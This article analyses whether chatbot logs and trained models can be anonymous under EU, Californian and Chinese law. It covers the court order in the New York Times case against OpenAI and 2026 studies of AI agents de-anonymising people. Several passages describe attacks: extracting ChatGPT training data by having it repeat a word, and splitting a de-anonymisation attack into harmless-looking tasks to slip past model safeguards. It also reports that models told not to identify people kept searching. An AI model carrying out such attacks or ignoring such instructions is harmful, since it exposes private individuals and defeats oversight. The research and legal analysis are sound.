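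The contractor is also a processor, and in the EDPB's view, data that is personal for a controller is also personal for its processor, even if the processor cannot identify anyone from it. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) calls this striking because the SRB had itself shared its data with a processor, though the Court could not take that into account. If the EDPB is right, the judgment does not help an ordinary grading contractor, though it might help a university that received the logs for its own independent research.

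**The duty to inform depends on whether the original controller can identify people.** The SRB could identify the investors when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them at that point who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. The Court reasoned that people need this information to decide whether to hand over their data. The chat provider must therefore disclose in its privacy notice that contractors receive conversations, even if the codes prevent them from identifying users. If the provider relies on consent, leaving this out could also invalidate the consent.

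### The EDPB's draft test

The EDPB lost its argument about pseudonymised data in court and then had to incorporate the ruling into its guidance. On 7 July 2026, it adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) to update a 2014 opinion.

Under the draft, data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody relevant can identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others enough to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, which is enough to identify him. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero.

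The "means" include web searches, hiring a specialist and using a legal right to obtain more information. The abilities of actors such as rogue employees, neighbours, journalists, hackers and foreign intelligence agencies may also count. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would try to identify someone, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. It expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper.

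A company can assess whether its data is anonymous in two ways. The contextual approach examines what each likely holder could realistically do to identify people. It follows the legal standard exactly, but the company may overlook a holder's abilities and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. The simplified approach ignores differences between holders and treats data as personal if anyone could identify a person from it. This is safer and easier, but it may classify data as personal when it legally is not. The EDPB suggests that companies can start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if the data fails.

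Both approaches use the same three criteria. For No Linkage, the table follows the wording in Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

| Criterion | Data meets it if | A chat log with one code per account |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person | Nearly always fails, because all of a user's chats together form one long record |
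| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same person in another dataset | Fails if a chat repeats details from, say, a public profile |
| No Inference | Nobody can use the data to learn something specific about an identifiable person that could affect them and that general knowledge would not reveal | Fails if a reader can work out who has an illness |

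Data that meets all three criteria can safely count as anonymous. If it fails one, the company has to look further. When a record is unique, the company must check whether anyone could use it to single out a real person. When a record matches another dataset, the company must combine the two and test the result again. Suppose both datasets contain only a person's sex, year of birth and part of a postcode. If several people share those details, the match identifies nobody, but it would identify someone if the other dataset also had names.

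This further step is essential for chats because almost any sentence of more than a few words is unique. If unique records were always personal data, nearly all free text would be personal data forever.

A dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a company that doesn't handle the personal and anonymous parts separately must treat the entire dataset as containing personal data. A provider with 10 million harmless chats and a few hundred revealing ones therefore can't call the collection anonymous until it finds the revealing ones and removes them. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reads the draft less strictly than its text, as letting companies judge each record separately.

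The EDPB also gives contracts little weight. A law against re-identification can make it unlikely enough to ignore, unless there is evidence that people break that law, but a contractual promise can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB may not have applied this consistently. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) describes criticism of the EDPB's comments on search data that Google must share with competitors. The EDPB called the data highly unique but accepted anonymisation that relied partly on contracts. It defends this on the grounds that EU competition law required the sharing, and it cautioned that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere.

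Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB did not appear to have published a final version by early December. Its separate guidelines on pseudonymisation, released for consultation in January 2025, also needed revision after the SRB judgment. That work was still under way in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026).

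National authorities are acting before the text is final. On 23 September 2026 the Garante fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million for unlawfully processing patients' data. The lesson, according to Rock Consultancy's *Italian Regulator Fines IQVIA €7 Million* (2026), is that removing names doesn't make patient data anonymous if someone can still single out a patient.

### The Californian and Chinese definitions

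The CCPA excludes "deidentified" information, which section 1798.140 defines as information that cannot reasonably be used to infer information about a particular consumer, or otherwise be linked to one. The business must also meet three conditions:

- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the information with a consumer or household
- publicly commit to keeping it deidentified and not trying to re-identify it, except to test its own methods
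- bind every recipient by contract to the same rules

California therefore makes promises part of the definition, while the EDPB treats them as a weak supplement. California's approach has a practical advantage because a regulator can hold a company to a public promise without first proving that someone could identify a person in the data. But a company that makes these promises must still meet the technical requirement.

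Article 73 of the PIPL defines anonymisation as processing personal data so that it cannot identify a specific person and nobody can restore it. The definition includes no reference to reasonable effort or to whose abilities count. Read literally, it requires identification to be impossible, a standard that hardly any detailed data could meet. A regulator would presumably apply it less strictly, but a provider can't be sure of that from the text.

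### One chat excerpt, two versions

Suppose the woman in Lyon signs her question with her name and telephone number, and the provider's filter removes both. With an invented village name, this remains:

> My sister runs the only bakery in Valbrune and has just found out that she has multiple sclerosis. Does she have to tell her landlord?

Under the GDPR, this text is still personal data about the sister, because a quick web search for the bakery would probably find her name. It fails all three of the EDPB's criteria, and the further analysis doesn't show that it is anonymous. The author is harder to identify from the text alone, especially if the sister has several siblings, but the neighbours may well know who wrote it.

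The same sentence about a small town in California would fail the CCPA's definition despite the provider's public commitment and contracts, because it can reasonably be used to infer a particular resident's illness. A version about a Chinese village would fail Article 73 of the PIPL because it identifies a specific person.

A filter that removes only names and numbers protects the author more than the people she writes about. The EDPB drew a similar distinction in its comments to the European Commission on Google's search data (Talus, 2026). The competition rules require Google to anonymise the data of the person searching, but the GDPR still applies to other people whose data appears in the searches.

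Now suppose the provider edits the sentence more heavily:

> My sister rents premises for her business and has just found out that she has a chronic illness. Does she have to tell her landlord?

The three laws now lead to different results.

| | Result for the edited sentence |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably anonymous for an independent researcher who receives nothing else. Still personal for the provider if it keeps the original and can match the two |
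| CCPA | Deidentified if the provider also takes the required measures, makes the public commitment and binds recipients by contract |
| PIPL | Probably anonymised if the provider deletes the original. Doubtful if it keeps the original, because it could then restore the missing details |

If the provider didn't make the public commitment, it couldn't call the sentence deidentified under California law. It could still argue that the sentence isn't personal information, because nobody can reasonably link it to anyone.

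The edited sentence would still help teach a model about tenancy law, but other chats lose more of their training value when edited this way. If someone asks whether a multiple sclerosis drug is safe during pregnancy, for example, removing the illness and the drug leaves nothing worth training on.

### Anonymisation as a choice

None of the three laws requires a provider to anonymise chats. Providers do so mainly to keep or share the chats outside the laws' scope, or to reduce the harm if they leak. Even for web-scraped training data, the EDPB lists anonymisation among the measures a company "could" apply.

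Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so under the GDPR the provider needs a legal basis for it, and an Article 9 exception if the chats contain health data. If anonymisation is part of an existing activity and serves the same purpose, the EDPB presumes that the activity's legal basis and exception cover it. If the provider relies on legitimate interests, anonymising the data quickly and then deleting the originals counts in its favour.

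The provider must describe the result honestly. Under the EDPB's draft, companies should not call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified. This could become a problem for Anthropic because its "de-identified" training copies are presumably still linked to accounts.

### Whether a model trained on chats is anonymous

A provider could also delete its chats after training and keep only the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to storing it, and nobody can demand that the provider remove their data from it.

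Hamburg's data protection authority made the strongest case for this view in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a model stores no personal data because training breaks text into tokens and leaves only numbers that capture general relationships between them. People would still have rights over prompts and answers, but not over the model itself. Training would also have to comply with the GDPR, though a violation during training wouldn't make later use of the model unlawful.

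The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities decide case by case, using the developer's records of how it selected and filtered the data and how well the model resisted attacks. A developer without adequate records may violate its duty to demonstrate compliance, regardless of what the model contains. If the model is anonymous and its later use involves no personal data, unlawful training doesn't affect that use.

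Experiments support the EDPB's position. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found memorised training text in more than 600. Some included names, telephone numbers and email addresses, and some of the text appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually produced other text, including passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct training examples for about $200.

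Hamburg's paper argued that extraction attacks could require disproportionate effort, which is hard to maintain when an attack costs $200. Its argument about tokens is also unconvincing. A compressed medical file consists only of numbers too, but nobody would call it anonymous if a common program could restore it.

However, these experiments mainly recovered text from the web, where the same passage often appears many times. Models memorise repeated text much more readily, and most private chats appear only once, so the risk for any one chat is probably small. But if a provider trained on 100 million chats and an attacker could recover one in a million, 100 chats would be exposed. Since the EDPB's draft requires protection for every person in a dataset, that model would probably not be anonymous.

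The draft also suggests a way to tell whether a model has revealed something about a person or just made a good guess. The developer trains one model on the full training data and another on the same data without anything about the sister, then asks both what illness the baker in Valbrune has. If both answer "multiple sclerosis" once in 100 attempts, the answer is a guess from general knowledge. If the first model gives that answer 40 times and the second gives it once, the first model's answer depends on her data.

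No company can train a large model twice for every person in its chats. It can instead plant invented secrets in the training data and try to extract them, which gives an estimate of how much the model memorises. Or it can use differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training to limit the influence of each record. In its simplest form, it guarantees that

P(answer from a model trained on D) ≤ e^ε × P(the same answer from a model trained on D′)

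where the developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. With ε = 1, the chance of the revealing answer could rise from 1% to at most about 2.7%, far below the 40% in the example. This covers the sister only if the method treats everything about her as one record. If several customers also mention her illness in their chats, a guarantee for each separate chat protects her less. More noise also tends to make the model worse, so a provider that wants a strong guarantee has to accept less accurate answers.

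## The ChatGPT logs ordered into court and the experiments on identifying users

In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the newspapers and authors suing it. OpenAI had removed names and other identifiers from the chats, and the court treated this as one of the safeguards for users' privacy. Over the following months, researchers published several experiments in which AI models identified the speakers in texts stripped of names.

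### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The court later combined this case with similar ones, 16 in all according to National Law Review (2026). Under the American procedure called discovery, each side must hand over relevant evidence. The publishers wanted chat logs because they believe ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users.

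In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting chats they might need. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted, but didn't get a clear answer. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

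OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that this would force it to disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats would add nothing, since it still had tens of billions of others. Wang rejected this in a second *Order* (2025). She gave the example of a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If such users delete more than others, the remaining chats understate the copying. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, agreed in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

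The judges had a good reason to look at deleted chats, but not to have all of them kept. A random sample would have been enough to check whether deleted chats differ from the rest, and Wang had invited the parties to propose such limits.

Wang stressed at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that nobody would publish the data (Bloomberg, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). She relaxed it in October 2025 (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, 2025). OpenAI could again delete chats from 26 September onward, but it had to keep the chats it had already set aside and data from accounts the publishers had flagged.

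### The right to erasure

Suppose that in June 2025 the woman in Lyon deleted her chat about her sister's multiple sclerosis. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a controller must erase personal data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data or the person has successfully objected to its use. Wang's May order required OpenAI to keep such chats and made no exception for Europeans.

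Article 17 has two exceptions that might have helped OpenAI. A company may keep data to comply with a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from the law of the EU or a member state, so an order from New York doesn't qualify. A company may also keep data needed for legal claims, and the article doesn't limit this to claims in European courts. But it's hard to see why a copyright case would require every chat Europeans deleted over several months. OpenAI had also weakened this defence by telling Wang that the deleted chats were irrelevant.

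Article 48 of the GDPR also limits when companies can hand Europeans' chats to American lawyers under a US court order, but Article 49 allows transfers that are necessary for legal claims. In its 2018 guidelines on Article 49, the EDPB told companies to consider first whether anonymised data would be enough, then pseudonymised data, and to send only what is relevant.

In *Aérospatiale*, a 1987 case about French evidence, the US Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, although they should take the other country's interests into account. A company can therefore risk punishment by a New York court for deleting a chat and a fine from Ireland's data protection regulator for keeping it. No European authority appears to have announced a decision on how OpenAI handled this conflict. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's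 running account of the case, doesn't mention European users, so it's unclear whether their chats were among the 20 million.

The CCPA avoids the problem by letting businesses comply with court orders. By contrast, Article 41 of China's PIPL forbids companies from giving personal data stored in mainland China to foreign courts without the approval of the Chinese authorities.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

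The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. They chose the 20 million in August 2025 from a list that didn't show what the chats contained. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over the relevant chats, but the publishers demanded all of them. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. On 3 December she refused to reconsider, and the next day she extended the order to the authors' lawyers.

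In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) described how it had stripped the chats of names, contact details and identifying numbers. The process isn't designed to remove medical details, finances, trading strategies or confidential source code, so a stripped chat can still be very private. OpenAI also warned that people might still identify users, as happened in 2006, when AOL released the search queries of 650,000 people and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

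OpenAI's most practical argument was that the publishers didn't need all the chats. It proposed to search the sample for key terms and for passages matching the publishers' articles, and to hand over whatever it found. For the remaining chats, it would use classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to show how people use ChatGPT without revealing what they wrote. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were directly relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

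The publishers objected that the search methods could expose their lawyers' work. They also pointed to a music copyright case in which Anthropic had produced five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered to do so. It added that the Times had so far successfully resisted handing over its own employees' AI chats, partly to protect journalists' sources and unpublished work.

Wang considered the whole sample relevant because chats that reproduce articles could support the publishers' claims, and the rest bear on OpenAI's defence that people mainly use ChatGPT for other purposes. On privacy, she relied on three safeguards, which Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists as the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and a protective order, in which a court restricts what the parties may do with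 each other's evidence.

Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). This standard is lenient, so he didn't have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 judgment that stopped the wholesale disclosure of wiretapped telephone calls. Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT users had voluntarily sent their words to OpenAI. He also rejected the search proposal because a court doesn't have to choose the least burdensome form of discovery (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*).

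The point about voluntary disclosure is reasonable for users but doesn't apply to the people they write about, such as the sister in the bakery example, who never sent OpenAI anything.

OpenAI's proposal was better for privacy and would probably have served the case nearly as well. The publishers had fair reason to distrust totals calculated by their opponent, but could have checked the classifiers on a few thousand chats. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) criticised Wang for trusting anonymisation and giving users no say. The article refers to 20 million users, but the figure counts conversations, and some users may have had several in the sample.

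### What has happened since

OpenAI complied with the order. It gives the other side's lawyers and experts access to the stripped chats under controls meant to stop them from copying or printing anything that isn't directly relevant.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. The chats predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, report that she left the privacy safeguards to a confidential conference.

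The publishers also want the court to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A machine-written summary, Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, adds that OpenAI made billions of redactions, which hid the names of news outlets and journalists. If that is accurate, the redactions removed some of the evidence the publishers were looking for but left users' medical details in place.

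In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). The expert was working for OpenAI, and a search for exact copies misses close paraphrases. Still, the low number supports OpenAI's argument that it didn't need to disclose every chat. As of early November, the court had not decided whether it could resolve the case without a trial (Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026)).

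### Why removing names leaves people identifiable

Suppose a ChatGPT user mentions that she teaches the cello, moved from Porto a few years ago and has just recorded an album with her string quartet. In a country of 60 million people, perhaps one in 10,000 teaches the cello, or about 6,000 people. If one in 1,000 of those came from Porto, six remain, and probably only one of them has just recorded an album with a quartet. The chat contains no name, but a model with web search can look up quartets with new albums and read the members' biographies.

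Researchers knew long before chatbots that a few ordinary details can identify a person. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans could be uniquely identified by ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Identifying someone from ordinary prose used to require a person to read it, pick out the useful details and search for each one, but language models can now do all of this.

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The model inferred that one user lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with the city.

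Public collections of chats contain plenty of personal information. In 2024 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. They found personal data in unexpected places, including text that people wanted translated and code they wanted edited. Some chats also contained detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which a search for names and addresses would miss. Another team matched chats from such a collection to published news articles, showing that people can trace a chat through what its author later does with the answer.

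Writing style can also reveal who wrote a text. Researchers have long compared features such as word choice and sentence structure to tell whether two texts have the same author. But the main experiments of 2026 relied mostly on what people had written about themselves.

### The identification experiments of 2026

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists. One model picked out the 24 that mentioned published work, and another searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Li checked the seven highest-rated matches by hand and accepted six. Some were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, and others were papers with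 several authors, which only narrowed down who the interviewee could be.

Each attempt took about four minutes. The models' safeguards didn't prevent the attack, because Li divided it into harmless-looking tasks such as finding a paper that fits a description. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their interviews published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

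In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on more people. Their sample was 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. They removed names, links and usernames, and had a model search the web for each person. They also tried the method on 33 of Anthropic's interviews with scientists.

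Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm who the interviewees are, so Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had publicly answered questions on Reddit, and tested 15 model configurations on the artificial set.

| Experiment | Texts | Correctly identified | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, January | 24 interviews with scientists | 6 (25%) | Under $0.50 |
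| Lermen and colleagues, February | 33 interviews with scientists | 9 (27%) | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues, February | 338 Hacker News profiles | 226 (67%) | $1 to $4 |
| Wen and Li, October | All 1,250 interviews | 43 (3.4%) | Not stated |
| Wen and Li, October | 822 artificial interviews | Up to 48.3% | Not stated |

The success rates for scientists look high partly because both teams had selected interviews that discussed research. Li's six matches are about 5% of all 125 scientists. The matches to real interviews also rest on the researchers' judgment.

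False matches matter too, because an innocent person may be blamed for someone else's words. In the Hacker News test, the model's precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90%, and it gave 25 people the wrong name. In the test on interviews with scientists, precision was 82%, with nine right and two wrong. Wen and Li found that for six of their configurations, the model's confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were correct. When they counted only high-confidence answers, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97%.

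Lermen and colleagues also tested whether they could match people across two large collections without web search. A model summarised each person's posts, and software converted the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers. Models then compared the closest candidates and judged whether any was a convincing match. Starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system found 45.1% of their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News users, at 99% precision. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

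People were easier to match when they had written more. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, at 90% precision, the system correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose sets had ten or more in common.

Even without web search, three models in Wen and Li's test identified between 15% and 28% of the artificial interviewees from what the models had learned in training. Anyone can download these models, so a provider can't prevent this by monitoring how people use its service.

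Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models identified many people from Wikipedia text but performed poorly on anonymised court decisions.

### How well automatic redaction works

Software for removing personal data usually looks for fixed categories such as names, places, dates and phone numbers. Wen and Li tested one widely used program, Microsoft's Presidio, on 143 artificial interviews that at least one model had previously identified. They compared it with stronger methods, using 12 model configurations.

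| Protection | Share of text changed | Average identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | – | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages that a trained model considers risky removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio had masked the names, at least one configuration still identified 85.3% of the people. Presidio worked as designed, but a job, a project and a period of time can together identify someone without a name.

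Adding false details was slightly more effective than removing risky passages, but it doesn't suit every purpose. A researcher can't rely on an interview in which the speaker's city and employer are invented. Some models also attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still identified the right person.

Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone, which cut the average rate to 21.6%. But the models often kept searching. In 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the name had already appeared in its search results.

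Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to remove the risky combinations while keeping as much useful content as possible. They started with 53 of Anthropic's interviews that models had traced to one person or a small group. Their system, AURA, uses a model with web search to find what might identify the speaker, masks those passages, and writes vaguer replacements. Three models then tried to identify the speakers again:

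- after Presidio, they identified between 26 and 40 of the 53
- after an earlier rewriting method, between 10 and 12
- after the main versions of AURA, between none and seven

AURA kept between 72.0% and 76.1% of the information the researchers had listed as useful for analysis, so good protection meant losing about a quarter of it. These figures don't measure how much redacting a prompt worsens a chatbot's answers.

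A 2024 experiment by Li Siyan and colleagues did measure the quality of answers. In their system, PAPILLON, a small model on the user's side rewrites each prompt before sending it to a stronger model in the cloud, then uses the reply to write the final answer. The best version kept high answer quality for 85.5% of prompts while leaking 7.5% of the personal details. The researchers counted mainly explicit details such as names, so users might still be identifiable from the rest of the prompt.

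As with edited training data, the loss depends on the question. Someone asking which bus goes to the hospital can't leave out the town.

### Summaries instead of conversations

Companies and researchers often want to know how people use a chatbot in general and don't need to read particular chats. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in several steps:

1. A model summarises each chat and leaves out identifying details.
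2. Software groups chats with similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private information.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or chats.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for personal data, and analysts see only those that pass.

The Lyon question might end up in a group titled "Questions about illness and tenancy law", with no mention of the bakery. Anthropic used Clio to study a million chats and found, for example, that people often asked for help building websites and apps.

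Clio is much safer than publishing stripped chats, because an attacker can't search for details that are no longer there. But Anthropic's models still process every chat, and that step is still subject to the GDPR. Clio also relies on models to follow instructions and detect their own mistakes, and offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In 2025 Google researchers proposed Urania, a similar system that uses differential privacy to provide such a guarantee.

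OpenAI based its proposal to the court on the same idea. The company told Stein it had already studied a million ChatGPT messages without letting any researcher read them. Group descriptions or totals could have shown the publishers how often people use ChatGPT for news, but not whether an answer copied an article, so the publishers would still have needed the chats that matched their text.

### What the experiments mean for the court's logs

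The results on masking names apply most directly to the logs, because the stripping process OpenAI described to the court removes much the same kinds of details as Presidio does. The 20 million chats therefore can't safely be assumed to be anonymous, and under the EDPB's draft test they almost certainly aren't.

The success rates in these experiments don't carry over to the ChatGPT logs. Anthropic's interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result, which is close to asking for identifying details. Wen and Li chose people with a public presence online, and Lermen and colleagues chose people who had linked their own accounts. Many ChatGPT users reveal far less, and some prompts, such as a request for a pancake recipe, don't identify anyone.

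The logs also contain less about each user than a forum profile does. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of chats. If the total was 20 billion, the publishers received one chat in 1,000, and someone with 300 chats would have an average of 0.3 chats in the sample. The experiment with films suggests that the amount of information about each user greatly affects how easily they can be identified.

False matches would be a serious problem in a search on this scale. Suppose that 1% of chats contain enough to identify the user, and that a model correctly names half of those users but also gives a wrong name for 1% of the other chats. In a million chats, it would name 5,000 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its answers would be false. An attacker could reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person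 in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of those people, with 90% of its matches correct.

Even if a model could identify the user in only one chat in 1,000, that would expose 20,000 chats in the sample and another 88,000 in the additional 88 million.

None of the experiments involved people working under a court order. The lawyers and experts in the Times case have little reason to identify users, and misusing the chats could get them punished and end their careers. OpenAI's access controls also make it harder to feed the logs to a model with web search. So of Wang's three safeguards, the protective order probably protects users most. But it doesn't bind hackers, and if they stole the chats, only the removal of identifying details would still protect users.

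## The EU proposal to change the GDPR for AI

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rules on texts without names and adding a rule confirming that companies may train AI on personal data without consent. While EU legislators debated the proposal in 2026, researchers were showing that AI models can identify people in such texts. The EU's governments agreed on their own version in the Council in October 2026. Parliament had not agreed on one by early December, so none of the changes was law.

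The Commission published two proposals that day, both called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed changes to the GDPR are in COM(2025) 837. The other proposal, COM(2025) 836, amends the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems. The Council approved the AI Act amendments on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they took effect in July. They postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and let companies use sensitive data to detect bias where strictly necessary. They don't give providers a general right to train on chats.

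### Data that only some holders can identify

The Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the wording quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer, whether information is personal data would depend on who holds it. Information would not be personal data for a company that "cannot identify the natural person" by means it is reasonably likely to use, and would not become so merely because a later recipient might identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data falls outside the GDPR for a particular holder.

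A provider would have gained little for its own chat logs, because it knows which account each chat came from. An independent university that received the logs with codes instead of account names could have gained more, because it could have checked the logs against official criteria. But the bakery prompt would still have been personal data for the university, because it could find the sister with a web search.

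Supporters presented the new definition as a summary of existing case law. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, cites the SRB judgment, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The supporters' description is right about the definition's first two sentences but doubtful about the third. If the university sent its coded chats to a data broker that could match them to social media profiles, the GDPR would cover the transfer under the SRB judgment, but the university could argue that it doesn't under the Commission's wording.

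In February, the EDPB and the EDPS opposed the definition in their Joint Opinion 2/2026. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, added that the change would fragment the law, because the GDPR would apply to the same file when one company holds it but not when another does. EDRi describes the problem fairly, but the SRB judgment has already created it.

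The dispute over Article 41a was about who should set the criteria. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that the EDPB should not define the limits of its own power, and points out that courts generally won't review its guidelines. He writes for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that supported the Commission's main GDPR changes. The EDPB and the EDPS wanted the article deleted. Their concern was reasonable, because the Commission was promoting the reform to make European companies more competitive and might have set lax criteria. Companies can still challenge an order or fine that rests on the EDPB's guidelines, much as the SRB challenged the decision against it.

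### A provision on legitimate interests

The proposed Article 88c, which Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes in part, would have let companies rely on legitimate interests for the "development and operation of an AI system" unless another law required consent. They would still have had to weigh those interests against people's rights. They would also have had to explain more about the processing and give everyone an unconditional right to object.

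A provider that trains on chats must already pass a three-step test to rely on legitimate interests. Article 88c would have settled the first step, which most providers pass easily. They would still have had to show that the training was necessary and that users' interests didn't outweigh their own. The article would have made it harder to argue that training on chats always needs consent. In return, providers would have been legally required to offer the opt-out that many chatbots offer voluntarily. People mentioned in a chat, such as the sister with multiple sclerosis, could also have objected without giving reasons, if they had found out about the conversation.

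The Commission said it aimed to improve competitiveness while preserving existing protections. ICLE argued that the EDPB had accepted legitimate interests, but only in terms that left companies "without meaningful certainty". The law firm Noerr wrote that relying on consent for AI training was barely workable. That is true of text copied from the web, but a chatbot provider can ask its users for consent.

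The EDPB and the EDPS thought Article 88c unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests. If legislators kept the article, the two bodies wanted a clearer balancing test, better information for users and a clear right to object, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warned that the article could create a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable.

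These two objections are hard to reconcile, since an article that changes nothing can't create a presumption. EDRi's is probably closer to the truth. A judge is likely to give AI training somewhat more weight if the GDPR itself names it than if only the company's own assessment does.

### Sensitive data left in training sets

The fourth change was a new exception to Article 9, 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems even though the company didn't set out to collect it. Supporters argued that training sets the size of the web unavoidably include such data, and that without the exception, the Court of Justice's 2023 Meta judgment could make those training sets unlawful.

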